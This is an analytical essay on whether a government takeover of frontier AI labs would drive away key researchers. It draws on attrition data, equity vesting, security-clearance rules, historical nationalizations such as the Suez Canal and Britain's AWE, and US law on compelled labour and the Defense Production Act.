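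Most people who leave DeepMind go to a competitor. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of leavers went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If the government had taken over all four companies' labs, three in five leavers would have had to find another employer or stay at DeepMind.

### Why five key researchers are harder to keep than one

A low attrition rate is less reassuring for a small team. If five key researchers each have an 80 percent chance of staying for two years and decide independently, the chance that all five stay is 33 percent. At OpenAI's rate of 67 percent, it is 14 percent. Over one year, the chances are about 57 and 37 percent. So even without a takeover, a manager would probably lose at least one of the five within two years.

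But researchers often leave in groups. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found the start-up Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Two months earlier, John Jumper had left DeepMind for Anthropic, soon followed by two colleagues from AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein shapes that earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that unusually many researchers were starting companies and taking friends with them.

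The table shows how much this matters. In each row, every researcher has the same 80 percent chance of staying for two years.

| How the five decide | All five stay | All five leave | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 0.03% | 1 |
| 10% chance of leaving as a group, otherwise independently | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| All together or not at all | 80% | 20% | 1 |

The attrition rate is the same in every row, but the risk of losing the whole team rises from about one in 3,000 to one in five. A lab can usually cover for one missing specialist, but it might need a year to replace all five. A takeover would make a group exit more likely because it would give all five the same reason to leave on the same day.

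A team can also break up while most of its members stay at the lab. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. Over about five years, that is roughly 11 percent a year, an ordinary rate of turnover. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects within the past year, so reassignment may have done more than resignation to break up the team.

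The best-known group exit produced Anthropic. genaipod's *All at One Company* lists some of the people who left OpenAI together. Tom Brown was the lead author on the paper about GPT-3, which convinced many people that large language models would matter. Jared Kaplan had helped show that models improve predictably with more compute and data. Chris Olah was a pioneer in working out what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI lost this expertise at about the same time and still released ChatGPT two years later.

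Groups can also stay together for a long time. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there when it filed to go public in October 2026, and they hold nearly equal stakes (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). If each had independently faced the ordinary risk of leaving, the chance of all seven staying would have been under 2 percent. Founders have more reason to stay than most employees, though, and other founding teams have split up quickly. Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. In August 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave it within a year, The Next Web reports, and she was at OpenAI days later.

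### What Meta's money bought

In 2025, Meta tested how well money could draw researchers away from other companies. It was struggling to keep its own, and TechRepublic reported that only 3 of the 14 researchers credited on the 2023 paper about its Llama models still worked there. That summer, Meta set up a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

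Sam Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, several well-known OpenAI researchers had accepted offers from Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new unit.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had turned down a package from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a description that Meta disputed. He joined Meta anyway in October 2025. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had joined Meta but returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

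Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. He said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. He had a reason to want rivals to believe they were staying, but Zeki's data support him. In 2025, Anthropic made 22 hires per departure, compared with 3 at Meta.

More than a year later, Meta has a serious lab that is still behind the leaders. In October 2026, it introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. (The score is not for the Full version.)

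Writing before those models came out, jhallard explained Meta's trouble by comparing labs to professional sports teams, which need the right combination of people as well as expensive stars. Meta may also have started too far behind, and nobody knows how its models would have done without the new staff. Either way, a government that lost a lab's key researchers couldn't count on hiring an equally good team, even if Congress let it pay what Meta paid. A rival with that much money could also hire people away from a state-run lab one at a time, including some who had turned down earlier offers.

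### How shares keep people, and how they stop doing so

Labs give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them in installments, often over four years. Someone who quits normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

Suppose an engineer receives $8 million in shares that vest equally over four years. After one year, $2 million has vested, and leaving means giving up $2 million for each of the next three years. If the share price then triples, the engineer would give up $6 million a year by leaving. But the vested shares are also worth $6 million, which is enough for many people to retire on, so the engineer can more easily afford to leave.

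EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reaches that figure by multiplying the shares underlying staff awards by the $83 offer price in Anthropic's recent IPO. With about 5,300 employees, the average is $43.9 million. This overstates what most employees would receive, because it ignores taxes and the price they must pay to exercise their stock options, and because a few people hold far more than the rest. Still, International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) puts about 400 workers above $100 million.

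That helps estimate jhallard's "surprising fraction" of core researchers with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. About 400 of 5,300 employees is 7 to 8 percent. The share is probably higher among key researchers, who tend to have joined earlier and received larger grants.

Most of this wealth isn't cash yet. 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on the new millionaires, reports that eligible staff could sell at most 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Most ordinary employees have to sell through trading plans set up in advance, with a 60-day wait. The company is also releasing shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers and current and former staff other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Investors and staff can sell roughly 1.3 billion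 more by 2 February 2027, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results.

Unlike vesting, these limits don't tie anyone to the job, because an employee who resigns still owns the vested shares and can sell them when the restrictions end. But they delay the day when people have enough cash to leave comfortably. Staff would therefore have much more money in the bank at a takeover in late 2027 than they would have had at one in November 2026.

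Employees who can afford to leave don't necessarily want to. *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's staff declined to sell shares in early 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. At the offer price in November, the company was worth about three times as much. Since the listing, wealth advisers have described employees who are still confident in the company but worried about its volatile share price and eager to sell some of their shares. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of an exodus on the day of the listing, and two weeks later it's too early to tell whether one will happen.

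Anthropic's leaders worried about the effect of so much money even before the listing. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that the honest answer was "I would not be happy". Candidates have a reason to give a nobler answer, so the question probably doesn't filter out many people who came for the money.

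### What a buyout could do to unvested shares

If the government bought a lab, it would have to decide what to do with shares that staff had not yet earned. The engineer in the example has $6 million in vested shares and $18 million in unvested ones. The government could pay for the vested shares and cancel the rest. That would save money at first, but the engineer would lose $18 million and have little financial reason to stay.

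Paying the full $24 million immediately would be much more popular, but on the day the government took over, the engineer would lose their financial reason to stay.

The government could instead turn the unvested shares into cash and pay it on the original schedule, as corporate buyers often do. The engineer would then receive $6 million a year for three more years, but only while still working there. This is probably the best of the three options for a government that wants to keep people. But the payments would stop after three years, and the engineer would lose the chance of another tripling in share price, which a private rival could still offer.

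The price would be contentious too. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, according to MarketWatch. Using the later price instead of the earlier one would cut every payout by about a fifth. Employees would have little formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, while the staff's special class of stock carries votes on only a few matters.

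### What else keeps people, and what drives them out

Researchers don't always move for money. Some want to try something other than training the largest models, and the need for chips evidently doesn't keep them at a big lab as long as investors will back them. The founders of Discovery Loop gave up access to Google's enormous computing resources. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, did the same to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. That buys a lot of compute, though far less than the leading labs have.

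Recent departures from DeepMind also suggest that people leave when the work changes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and delayed some sensitive ones by six months. Hurd's researchers think this may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. A former engineer told Nolan that those who came before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google.

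This is the closest the mobility data come to showing the effect of secrecy, and classified work would stay secret for much longer than six months. But current and former staff also blamed the departures on low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The new publication rules came at the same time, so nobody can say how many people left because of them.

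DeepMind has not necessarily lost capacity in its most important area, language models and related systems, either. Specialists in that area made up 19.2 percent of the people who left over the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined, which Zeki calls a net loss. But if two people joined for every one who left, 100 departures would include about 19 such specialists and 200 arrivals would include about 31. DeepMind would then have more of them than before, although the new ones might not be as good.

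### Researchers who could not get a clearance

A government could also lose researchers who wanted to stay. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025), a Boston Consulting Group report, estimates that foreign nationals hold 36 to 38 percent of US-based AI jobs at leading American AI companies. They make up 67 percent of the most-cited AI researchers at US institutions.

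Both numbers probably overstate how many researchers are foreign citizens, because they rely mainly on where people took their first degree. About 26 percent of the companies' AI staff had a first degree from outside the United States, and Lang and colleagues add 10 to 12 percentage points for foreigners who studied in America. Someone who graduated in Beijing and later became a US citizen would count as foreign. The second group also includes many university researchers, so its number doesn't measure how many of a lab's key researchers are foreign.

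Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally limits security clearances to US citizens. An agency can make an exception for a foreigner with special expertise, but only for a specific project. The person may see only what the government would be willing to release to their home country, and investigators must be able to check their past ten years. A British researcher might qualify for some work, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not. Chinese and Indian nationals make up nearly three-quarters of the foreigners who earn US doctorates in computer science and mathematics.

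If 37 percent of a lab's researchers were foreign nationals, spread evenly across its teams, a team of five would have about a 10 percent chance of consisting entirely of citizens. Even if half of that 37 percent had in fact become citizens, the chance would be 36 percent, so a citizens-only rule would take someone from nearly two-thirds of such teams. Across the whole lab, the rule could remove as many people in one day as ordinary attrition does in one to three years, whether or not those people approved of the takeover.

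The damage would depend on how much of the work the government classified. Foreign researchers could keep training new models if it classified only military uses of finished ones, but they could not do the lab's main work if it classified the training methods or the model weights. The June 2026 export order, which briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models, was closer to the second case, although it was not a clearance rule.

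According to jhallard, officials could reward cooperative labs with exemptions, which would draw foreign researchers to them. Officials could also use visas to apply pressure. A government determined to keep a particular foreign scientist could probably find a legal way to do it, but keeping hundreds would mean relaxing the rules that were supposed to protect the project.

Researchers who lost access would probably look for another American job first. Lang and colleagues found that salaries for top AI roles at five foreign companies averaged about $134,000, half the average at five leading US companies, excluding shares and bonuses. If every US frontier lab had the same clearance rules, this pay gap would no longer help keep those researchers in the country.

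## What happened to staff in other takeovers

Takeovers in other fields give some idea of how many people would leave a frontier lab because of a takeover, which the labs' ordinary turnover doesn't show. But the losses range from hardly anyone to most of the skilled staff in one night. In some places, heavy losses have also done less damage than the people who left expected.

### Startups that other companies bought

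Most employees of a startup have no say in its sale, and researchers at a nationalized lab would be in the same position. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, measured how often employees leave after their startup is bought.

Kim, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers to follow about 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups. Each startup was less than ten years old when another company bought it between 1990 and 2011. Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, since some of them may have helped arrange the sale.

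Because people in any new job are fairly likely to leave, Kim compared the acquired employees with people the same buyer had hired normally in the same year, matching the two groups by age, gender and earlier earnings. In the first year, 34 percent of the acquired employees and 12 percent of the normal hires left.

The startups lost more people than Kim's study counted, because Kim excluded the roughly one-tenth of acquired employees who never joined the buyer or stayed for less than two quarters. Of every 100 people who worked at a startup when it was sold, about 90 entered the study and about 59 remained after the first year.

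Census records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and some buyers probably wanted the technology more than the people. But if dismissals by those buyers explained the gap, startups with patents should have lost more of their staff than startups without them, and they didn't. Acquired employees who left were also not much more likely to end up unemployed than ordinary hires who left. These findings make mass dismissals an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out a smaller number of dismissals.

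High earners are usually less likely than others to quit, but among acquired employees they were more likely to. This difference appeared only from the second year, and Kim suggests that the high earners may have been waiting for shares to vest. A government that paid key researchers to stay might likewise see few of them leave in the first year and more leave afterwards.

The gap between the two companies' cultures also mattered. Kim estimated how entrepreneurial each company was by how many of its former employees had left for other startups. With ordinary hires as the baseline, acquired employees whose startup was more entrepreneurial than the buyer were about 50 percent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired employees. Ordinary hires who made an equally big change were no more likely to leave than other hires, presumably because they had chosen it. One former startup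 employee told Kim that the buyer's rules and internal language took months to learn. Moving to a government department would be a bigger change than joining most of the buyers in the study.

Buyers can learn to reduce the extra turnover from a poor match. It fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each startup a company had bought before. A government taking over its first frontier lab would have no such experience.

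A later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found smaller gaps where the founders stayed, where the buyer kept the startup separate, and among employees who had been there longer. A government could copy the first two conditions by leaving a lab's management alone and not merging the lab with anything. It could not change how long staff had worked there, and at the growth rate in Zeki Data's figures, about six in ten of Anthropic's technical staff at the end of a year would have joined during that year.

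Startup sales are probably the best available guide to what would happen if a government took over one lab while its rivals kept hiring. If a takeover had the same effect as an average startup sale, five key researchers would have about a 13 percent chance of all staying for the first year, assuming they decided independently. At the rate for ordinary hires, the chance would be 53 percent. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving* also reports that acquired employees who left were more likely to start competing businesses.

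The study is a poor guide to a takeover of every lab, because its subjects could work for any other technology company. It also doesn't measure what happened to the startups' products.

### The Suez Canal in 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956. Most of its pilots, who boarded each ship to guide it through, were foreigners. The decree ordered staff to stay at their posts or face prison, but Egypt let the pilots leave when they decided to go.

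At midnight on Friday, 14 September, 93 pilots walked off the job and left the country, many without most of their belongings. "We cannot work with a gun in our backs", said James Peters, a captain with 18 years on the canal. Time's *Nasser Reacts* reports that Egypt had 65 pilots left, only 33 of them with experience of the canal. Egypt had lost 59 percent of its pilots in one night, and probably about three-quarters of the experienced ones.

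Traffic hardly changed after these men left, although the British and French governments had expected Egypt to fail without them. According to Time's *Under New Management*, 2,432 ships passed through in the eight weeks after the seizure, 301 of them in the week after the walkout, so the average before the walkout was about 304 a week. The canal authority cut convoys from three a day to two, but restored the third after a few days. Some British and French ships sailed around Africa instead, which helped to prevent queues. The remaining pilots still had about as many ships to guide as before, so each had to do the work of more than two pilots until new ones were ready.

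British Movietone News' *Canal Zone* (1956) shows the first pilots from the Soviet Union arriving to help within days of the walkout. Experienced pilots from other ports already knew how to handle large ships in narrow, shallow water. The rest of the job was knowing one 103-mile route, which the pilots who stayed could teach them as they worked.

War closed the canal at the start of November, so this first test lasted only about six weeks. But Egypt also ran the canal successfully after it reopened in 1957, so the early results don't seem to have been luck.

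The people who left the Suez Canal may have fared worse than the canal did. In November 1958, a member of the British Parliament asked how many of the British canal pilots were still unemployed, and the minister had no new figure to give (Hansard, 1958). Their knowledge of the canal was worth little to any other employer, and they must have known that when they walked out.

Most of the foreign pilots left a well-paid specialty that no other employer could offer them, which counts against the argument that AI researchers would stay because they have nowhere better to go. However, the pilots' governments were on the other side of the dispute, although the British pilots denied that Western pressure made them quit, according to a newsreel script held by Learning on Screen. American researchers whose own government took over their lab would have less reason to walk out together, though their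 foreign colleagues might feel more as the pilots did.

### Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory in 2021

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. *No Go for GOCO*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how AWE was run before 2021. The government owned its sites and a private contractor ran them. The American arms company Lockheed Martin had a controlling interest in the contractor. On 1 July 2021 the Ministry of Defence took over the operating company and its staff of about 6,000.

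When AWE returned to public ownership, existing employees kept their contractual pay, including incentives, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2023). The government later exempted AWE from its limits on public-sector pay so that it could negotiate its own deals with the unions. Prospect, one of those unions, complained in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) that AWE had failed to engage with its workforce before the transfer.

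Few people left AWE. Attrition was 8.2 percent in the year to March 2022, which included the transfer, and 8.1 percent the following year, according to AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023*. It then fell to 6.3 percent, according to AWE's *Annual report and accounts 2023 24*. The workforce grew from 5,932 at the end of 2020 to 7,140 in March 2024. The number of scientists also rose each year, so there was no net loss of scientists behind the overall growth.

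These reports give no attrition rate for the last year under the contractor. AWE says only that the rate fell during the pandemic and had been rising since April 2021, three months before the transfer. So it's impossible to say how many people left because of the change of owner. Even if everyone who left did so for that reason, the loss would have been smaller than the 11 to 20 percent a year that LinkedIn data imply for frontier labs without a takeover.

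State ownership affected the top of the organization more. The best-paid person received about £1.2 million in 2020, but only an annualized £452,000 in 2023–24. Part of that drop came from a new chief executive who hadn't yet received a bonus. Median pay rose by about a tenth in two years, somewhat less than prices.

Alison Atkinson, AWE's chief executive during the transfer, resigned less than two years later. Before the change of owner, AWE had bought out the long-term incentives she was still earning, and she had to repay £142,500 of that money when she resigned. A permanent successor took over almost 11 months after she stepped down, but her departure barely affected the attrition rate.

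Much of AWE's output is secret, and the results it has published for the year to March 2025 are mixed. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reports that it reached 94 percent of its planned milestones. It scored 63 percent on its order book and had equipment available 62 percent of the time, both against a target of 85. AWE attributes its failing infrastructure to years of low investment, which began long before the state took over. In March 2025, the nuclear regulator ended more than a decade of extra scrutiny of AWE's main site. These results don't look like a collapse, but nobody knows how the contractor would have done if it had stayed in charge.

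The low attrition is less surprising given how little the takeover changed for most staff. They kept the same employer, the same warheads to work on and the same customer. They already had security clearances and had no startup shares to lose. They couldn't take their specialty to a domestic rival, since AWE is Britain's only nuclear weapons laboratory. A frontier lab would look more like AWE after several years of soft nationalization, once the people who objected to classified work had left and the others had got used to it.

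### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022

In March 2022, Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Russia put its state nuclear company, Rosatom, in charge. Employees of Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that had run the plant, eventually had to sign a contract with the Russian operator and take Russian citizenship to keep their jobs.

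Energoatom says that employees faced pressure to sign, some of it physical. The Kyiv Independent reports that at least one died after being beaten in a police station for refusing to cooperate. Most employees still refused, or left before they had to decide. Dmytro Orlov, the exiled mayor of the town beside the plant, says in *Only a minority of Zaporizhzhia NPP employees went to work* that just over 2,000 of about 11,000 employees signed, and that most of those who signed were manual workers.

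Orlov supports Ukraine and was counting from exile, but both sides agree that most of the workforce was gone. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said in January 2023 that it had fallen from around 10,000 to 3,000 or fewer, according to the Kyiv Independent. World Nuclear News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight* reports that the governor Russia installed in the region gave a figure of 3,000 to 3,500, compared with 11,500 at full operation. By either account, the workforce had fallen by about 70 percent.

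In February 2024, the managers of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant barred everyone who still worked for Energoatom. They told the IAEA that they had enough certified staff and that every position was filled. A later IAEA statement reported about 5,000 staff and 800 open positions, so either the managers had been too optimistic or the plant's needs had grown. But Rosatom normally runs its plants with far fewer people than Ukraine does, so the shortage is smaller than the fall in staff numbers suggests.

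Rosatom brought in specialists from its own plants, which have many reactors of the same Soviet design. The reactor operators, who need about ten years of training, were harder to replace. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* reports Ukrainian claims of a severe shortage. But Grossi said in 2026 that staffing was "not a major issue".

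Both could be right, because reactors in cold shutdown need far fewer people than reactors producing electricity. The plant stopped generating in September 2022, mainly because of the fighting around it, and later lost the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. The replacements have kept an idle plant reasonably safe, although the IAEA has worried about the lack of maintenance staff. No one yet knows whether the replacements could run six reactors at full power.

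A frontier lab's staff would probably not resist their own government as strongly as Ukrainians resisted an invading army. Still, most of the Ukrainian workforce did not sign even under threat of violence, and the threat gave those who did little reason to do more than they were told.

### German engineers in the Soviet Union

Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and security officers took more than 2,000 German engineers, scientists and technicians from their homes in the Soviet occupation zone and put them on trains to the Soviet Union, along with thousands of relatives. Many of the specialists had spent the previous year working for Soviet-run institutes in Germany, and hardly any expected to move. They had no choice about going and couldn't leave until the Soviet government let them, but the leading specialists were well paid by local standards.

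More than 150 of them went to a new missile institute near Moscow. Their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, had worked on the guidance of the V-2, the German missile of the Second World War. At first they were useful. In the autumn of 1947, they helped Soviet engineers launch V-2s assembled from captured parts. Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance engineer, recalls in his memoirs that two of the Germans found out why an early launch had gone off course. A year later, the Soviet engineers flew their own copy of the missile.

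After that, the Soviet government needed the Germans less and trusted them no more than before. It moved them to an island in a lake northwest of Moscow and had them design new missiles, including one meant to fly about 3,000 kilometers. It built none of them. Soviet engineers studied the proposals but told the Germans little about their own work, so the Germans couldn't learn from the latest tests. The government sent them home in the early 1950s. Historians disagree about how many of the Germans' ideas ended up in later Soviet missiles.

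Engineers in the aircraft industry, which received more than half of the specialists, had a different experience. In Kuibyshev, now Samara, a group under the Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner worked with Soviet colleagues on a powerful turboprop engine that became the NK-12, which still powers Russia's Tu-95 bomber. Brandner's group were captives too, but they had a central part in a project that the state intended to finish.

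So people can invent things under compulsion, at least when they can see a project through from design to testing. The rocket engineers also couldn't leave, but the Soviet Union wasted much of their ability by barring them from its most secret work. A government that kept a lab's foreign researchers in the country but denied them clearances would make the same mistake, even if it treated them far better.

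### Which takeovers resemble a frontier lab

The share of staff who left is a bad predictor of the damage. It mattered more whether other people had the same skills as those who left, and whether the job was to run something familiar or create something new.

| Takeover | Staff lost | Possible replacements | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup acquisitions | 34% in the first year | New hires from the job market | Developing products |
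| Suez Canal | 59% of pilots in one night | Pilots from other ports | Running a known system |
| AWE | About 8% a year at first | Few outside AWE | Maintaining warheads and designing a new one |
| Zaporizhzhia | About 70% within a year | Staff from Russian plants | Running a known system, mostly shut down |
| German rocket engineers | None could leave | Soviet engineers, within a few years | Copying a missile, then designing new ones |

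Egypt and Russia lost most of their skilled staff but kept operations running, because pilots and reactor operators who did much the same job elsewhere could replace them. Similarly, engineers from cloud companies or other labs could probably keep a finished AI model running, so a government that wanted only today's model could risk losing most of the staff.

Training the next model is much less like piloting a ship, because the people who know how to do it mostly work at a few competing labs, and each lab's methods differ in ways outsiders can't see. A government that had taken over every lab could move people between them, as Rosatom did with its operators, but the takeover might have driven people out of all the labs at once.

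AWE is designing a replacement warhead, but the work takes many years and builds on an existing stockpile. An unfilled post might delay it by months without anyone outside noticing. A frontier lab that leads its rivals by only a few months could lose that lead while trying to fill a post. AWE therefore shows that the state can take over an expert organization without causing large numbers of people to leave. It is much weaker evidence about whether a lab could keep its lead if a few people left.

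Kim's study is better evidence of how many would leave than any single case, because it covers thousands of takeovers, has a comparison group, and looks at technology workers who could easily find other jobs. If the state took over one lab, a reasonable starting estimate is that a third of the staff would leave in the first year. The estimate should be lower if the government kept the founders and changed little, and higher if it imposed secrecy or forced the lab to do work its staff had refused. If the state took over every lab, the estimate should be closer to AWE's 8 percent, provided the government protected pay as Britain did. The main reason not to rely on that figure is that most of the experienced Suez pilots left even though they had no rival canal to go to.

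## Whether a government could compel researchers to work or stop them leaving

Egypt threatened its canal pilots with prison but let them leave, while the Soviet Union forcibly moved its German engineers by train. A democratic government that took over a frontier lab would need legal authority to order a company to do certain work, order a person to work, or restrict where a person can go after quitting. The US government has broad power over companies but very little over who works for them. Its powers over people who quit are piecemeal and mostly affect foreigners and people who leave for foreign rivals.

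### The Defense Production Act binds companies

In February 2026, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act's main power of compulsion, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to accept "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)" that serve the national defense, and to put them ahead of all other work. Because employment contracts are excluded, the president can use this power to make a lab take on a government project, but not to make an engineer take or keep a job there.

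The same sentence also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", and this clause has no exception for employment. A government lawyer could argue that "services" include the work of individual researchers. The argument looks weak. Congress added "services" to this clause only in 1991, and adding one word would be an odd way to create a power to assign workers to employers. This reading would also let the president do under one half of the sentence what the other half rules out. Judges prefer to read a law in a way that avoids a conflict with the Constitution, and this reading would cause one.

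*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a report for Congress, explains that the original Act let the president requisition property and force the settlement of some labor disputes. Congress allowed both powers to lapse in 1953. The remaining personnel provisions are voluntary, letting the government hire people of outstanding ability and keep a reserve of executives willing to serve in an emergency. So the Act no longer authorizes the government to seize a lab, let alone its staff. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

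The Act could affect researchers more through their access to chips than through their contracts, if the president used it to reserve frontier compute for a state project. But the president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A rival lab would certainly challenge such a finding in court.

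### What the government could order a lab to do

The DPA's reach depends on what officials demand. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) starts with the simplest demand, a priority order, under which the government buys the same product as everyone else but is served first. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned it.

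The law is much less settled on whether the government can make a company accept work it doesn't want. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, it could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger argument because the allocation clause is broad.

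The government would find it harder to defend an order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Commerce Department's regulations normally let companies reject priority orders for things they don't supply, although the department can direct otherwise. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Courts might also ask whether the order forces a company to express values it rejects, which could violate the First Amendment. In the closest precedent, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government relied on a much vaguer law in that case.

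If the government won all these arguments, Anthropic would have to retrain the model, and its managers could face criminal penalties for willfully refusing. An engineer assigned to the job could still resign, because the order would bind the company, not its employees. If enough engineers resigned, the company might truly be unable to comply. The president can impose a contract only on someone he finds "capable of their performance", and a lab that had lost the relevant team might not be. Judges would probably give him some latitude in making that finding, but upholding it would not give the lab the staff to do the work.

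Officials may not need to win in court, because, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. Officials have continued to make threats. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defense official, promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative AI companies. Such threats work on executives because they have a company to lose, but a researcher with savings and other job offers has much less reason to give in.

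### How long the Act will last

As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is in force but due to expire on 11 December. Rozenshtein gave its expiry date as September 2026, which was correct in February. Congress had recently extended the Act to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It later extended the Act to the current date through a clause in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which President Trump signed, according to the American Public Power Association.

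Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act, possibly late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but companies still have to carry out existing ones. A lab therefore couldn't escape an existing order by waiting for the act to expire.

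A pending bill could matter more than the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 but let the president impose priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit is weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and do so often. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it.

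### Why the government can't simply order a civilian to work

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and banned "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. It binds the government as well as private employers. The Constitution Annotated, Congress's official commentary, defines involuntary servitude as work compelled by physical force, legal action or threats of either.

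The Supreme Court has struck down laws that punished people for quitting. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), it overturned a law that presumed workers guilty of fraud, and liable to hard labor, if they took an advance on their wages and then left. It overturned a similar Florida law in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), explaining that the Thirteenth Amendment was meant to maintain "completely free and voluntary labor" throughout the country. Justice Robert Jackson added that the right to change employers is a worker's main defense against bad pay, hours and treatment, and that employers have little reason to improve conditions if nobody can leave.

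A researcher who signed a four-year contract with a state lab could leave after one year. The lab might sue for damages or reclaim a signing bonus, but it couldn't have the researcher jailed or forced to return. The law also limits the financial penalties it can threaten. In 2019, a federal court in New York found that a recruiter had broken the law on forced labor by threatening Filipino nurses with a $25,000 penalty for quitting. A government that used the threat of huge repayments to keep researchers would invite the same complaint, although a judge might be less sympathetic to people with millions in shares.

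The Court has allowed a few exceptions, each with a long history. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), it let the authorities return deserting sailors to their ship, because the law had treated sailors' contracts as exceptional since ancient times. (Congress abolished imprisonment of merchant sailors for desertion in 1915.) In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), it upheld a Florida law that made able-bodied men work on local roads. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), it upheld military conscription, describing service in a war declared by Congress as a citizen's "supreme and noble duty".

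In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court held that psychological pressure alone did not amount to involuntary servitude under the criminal laws then in force. The operators of a dairy farm had kept two men with mental disabilities working in squalid conditions, partly by isolating them. Congress widened the servitude laws in 2000, but an official who told researchers that leaving would betray their country would presumably not violate even the wider laws.

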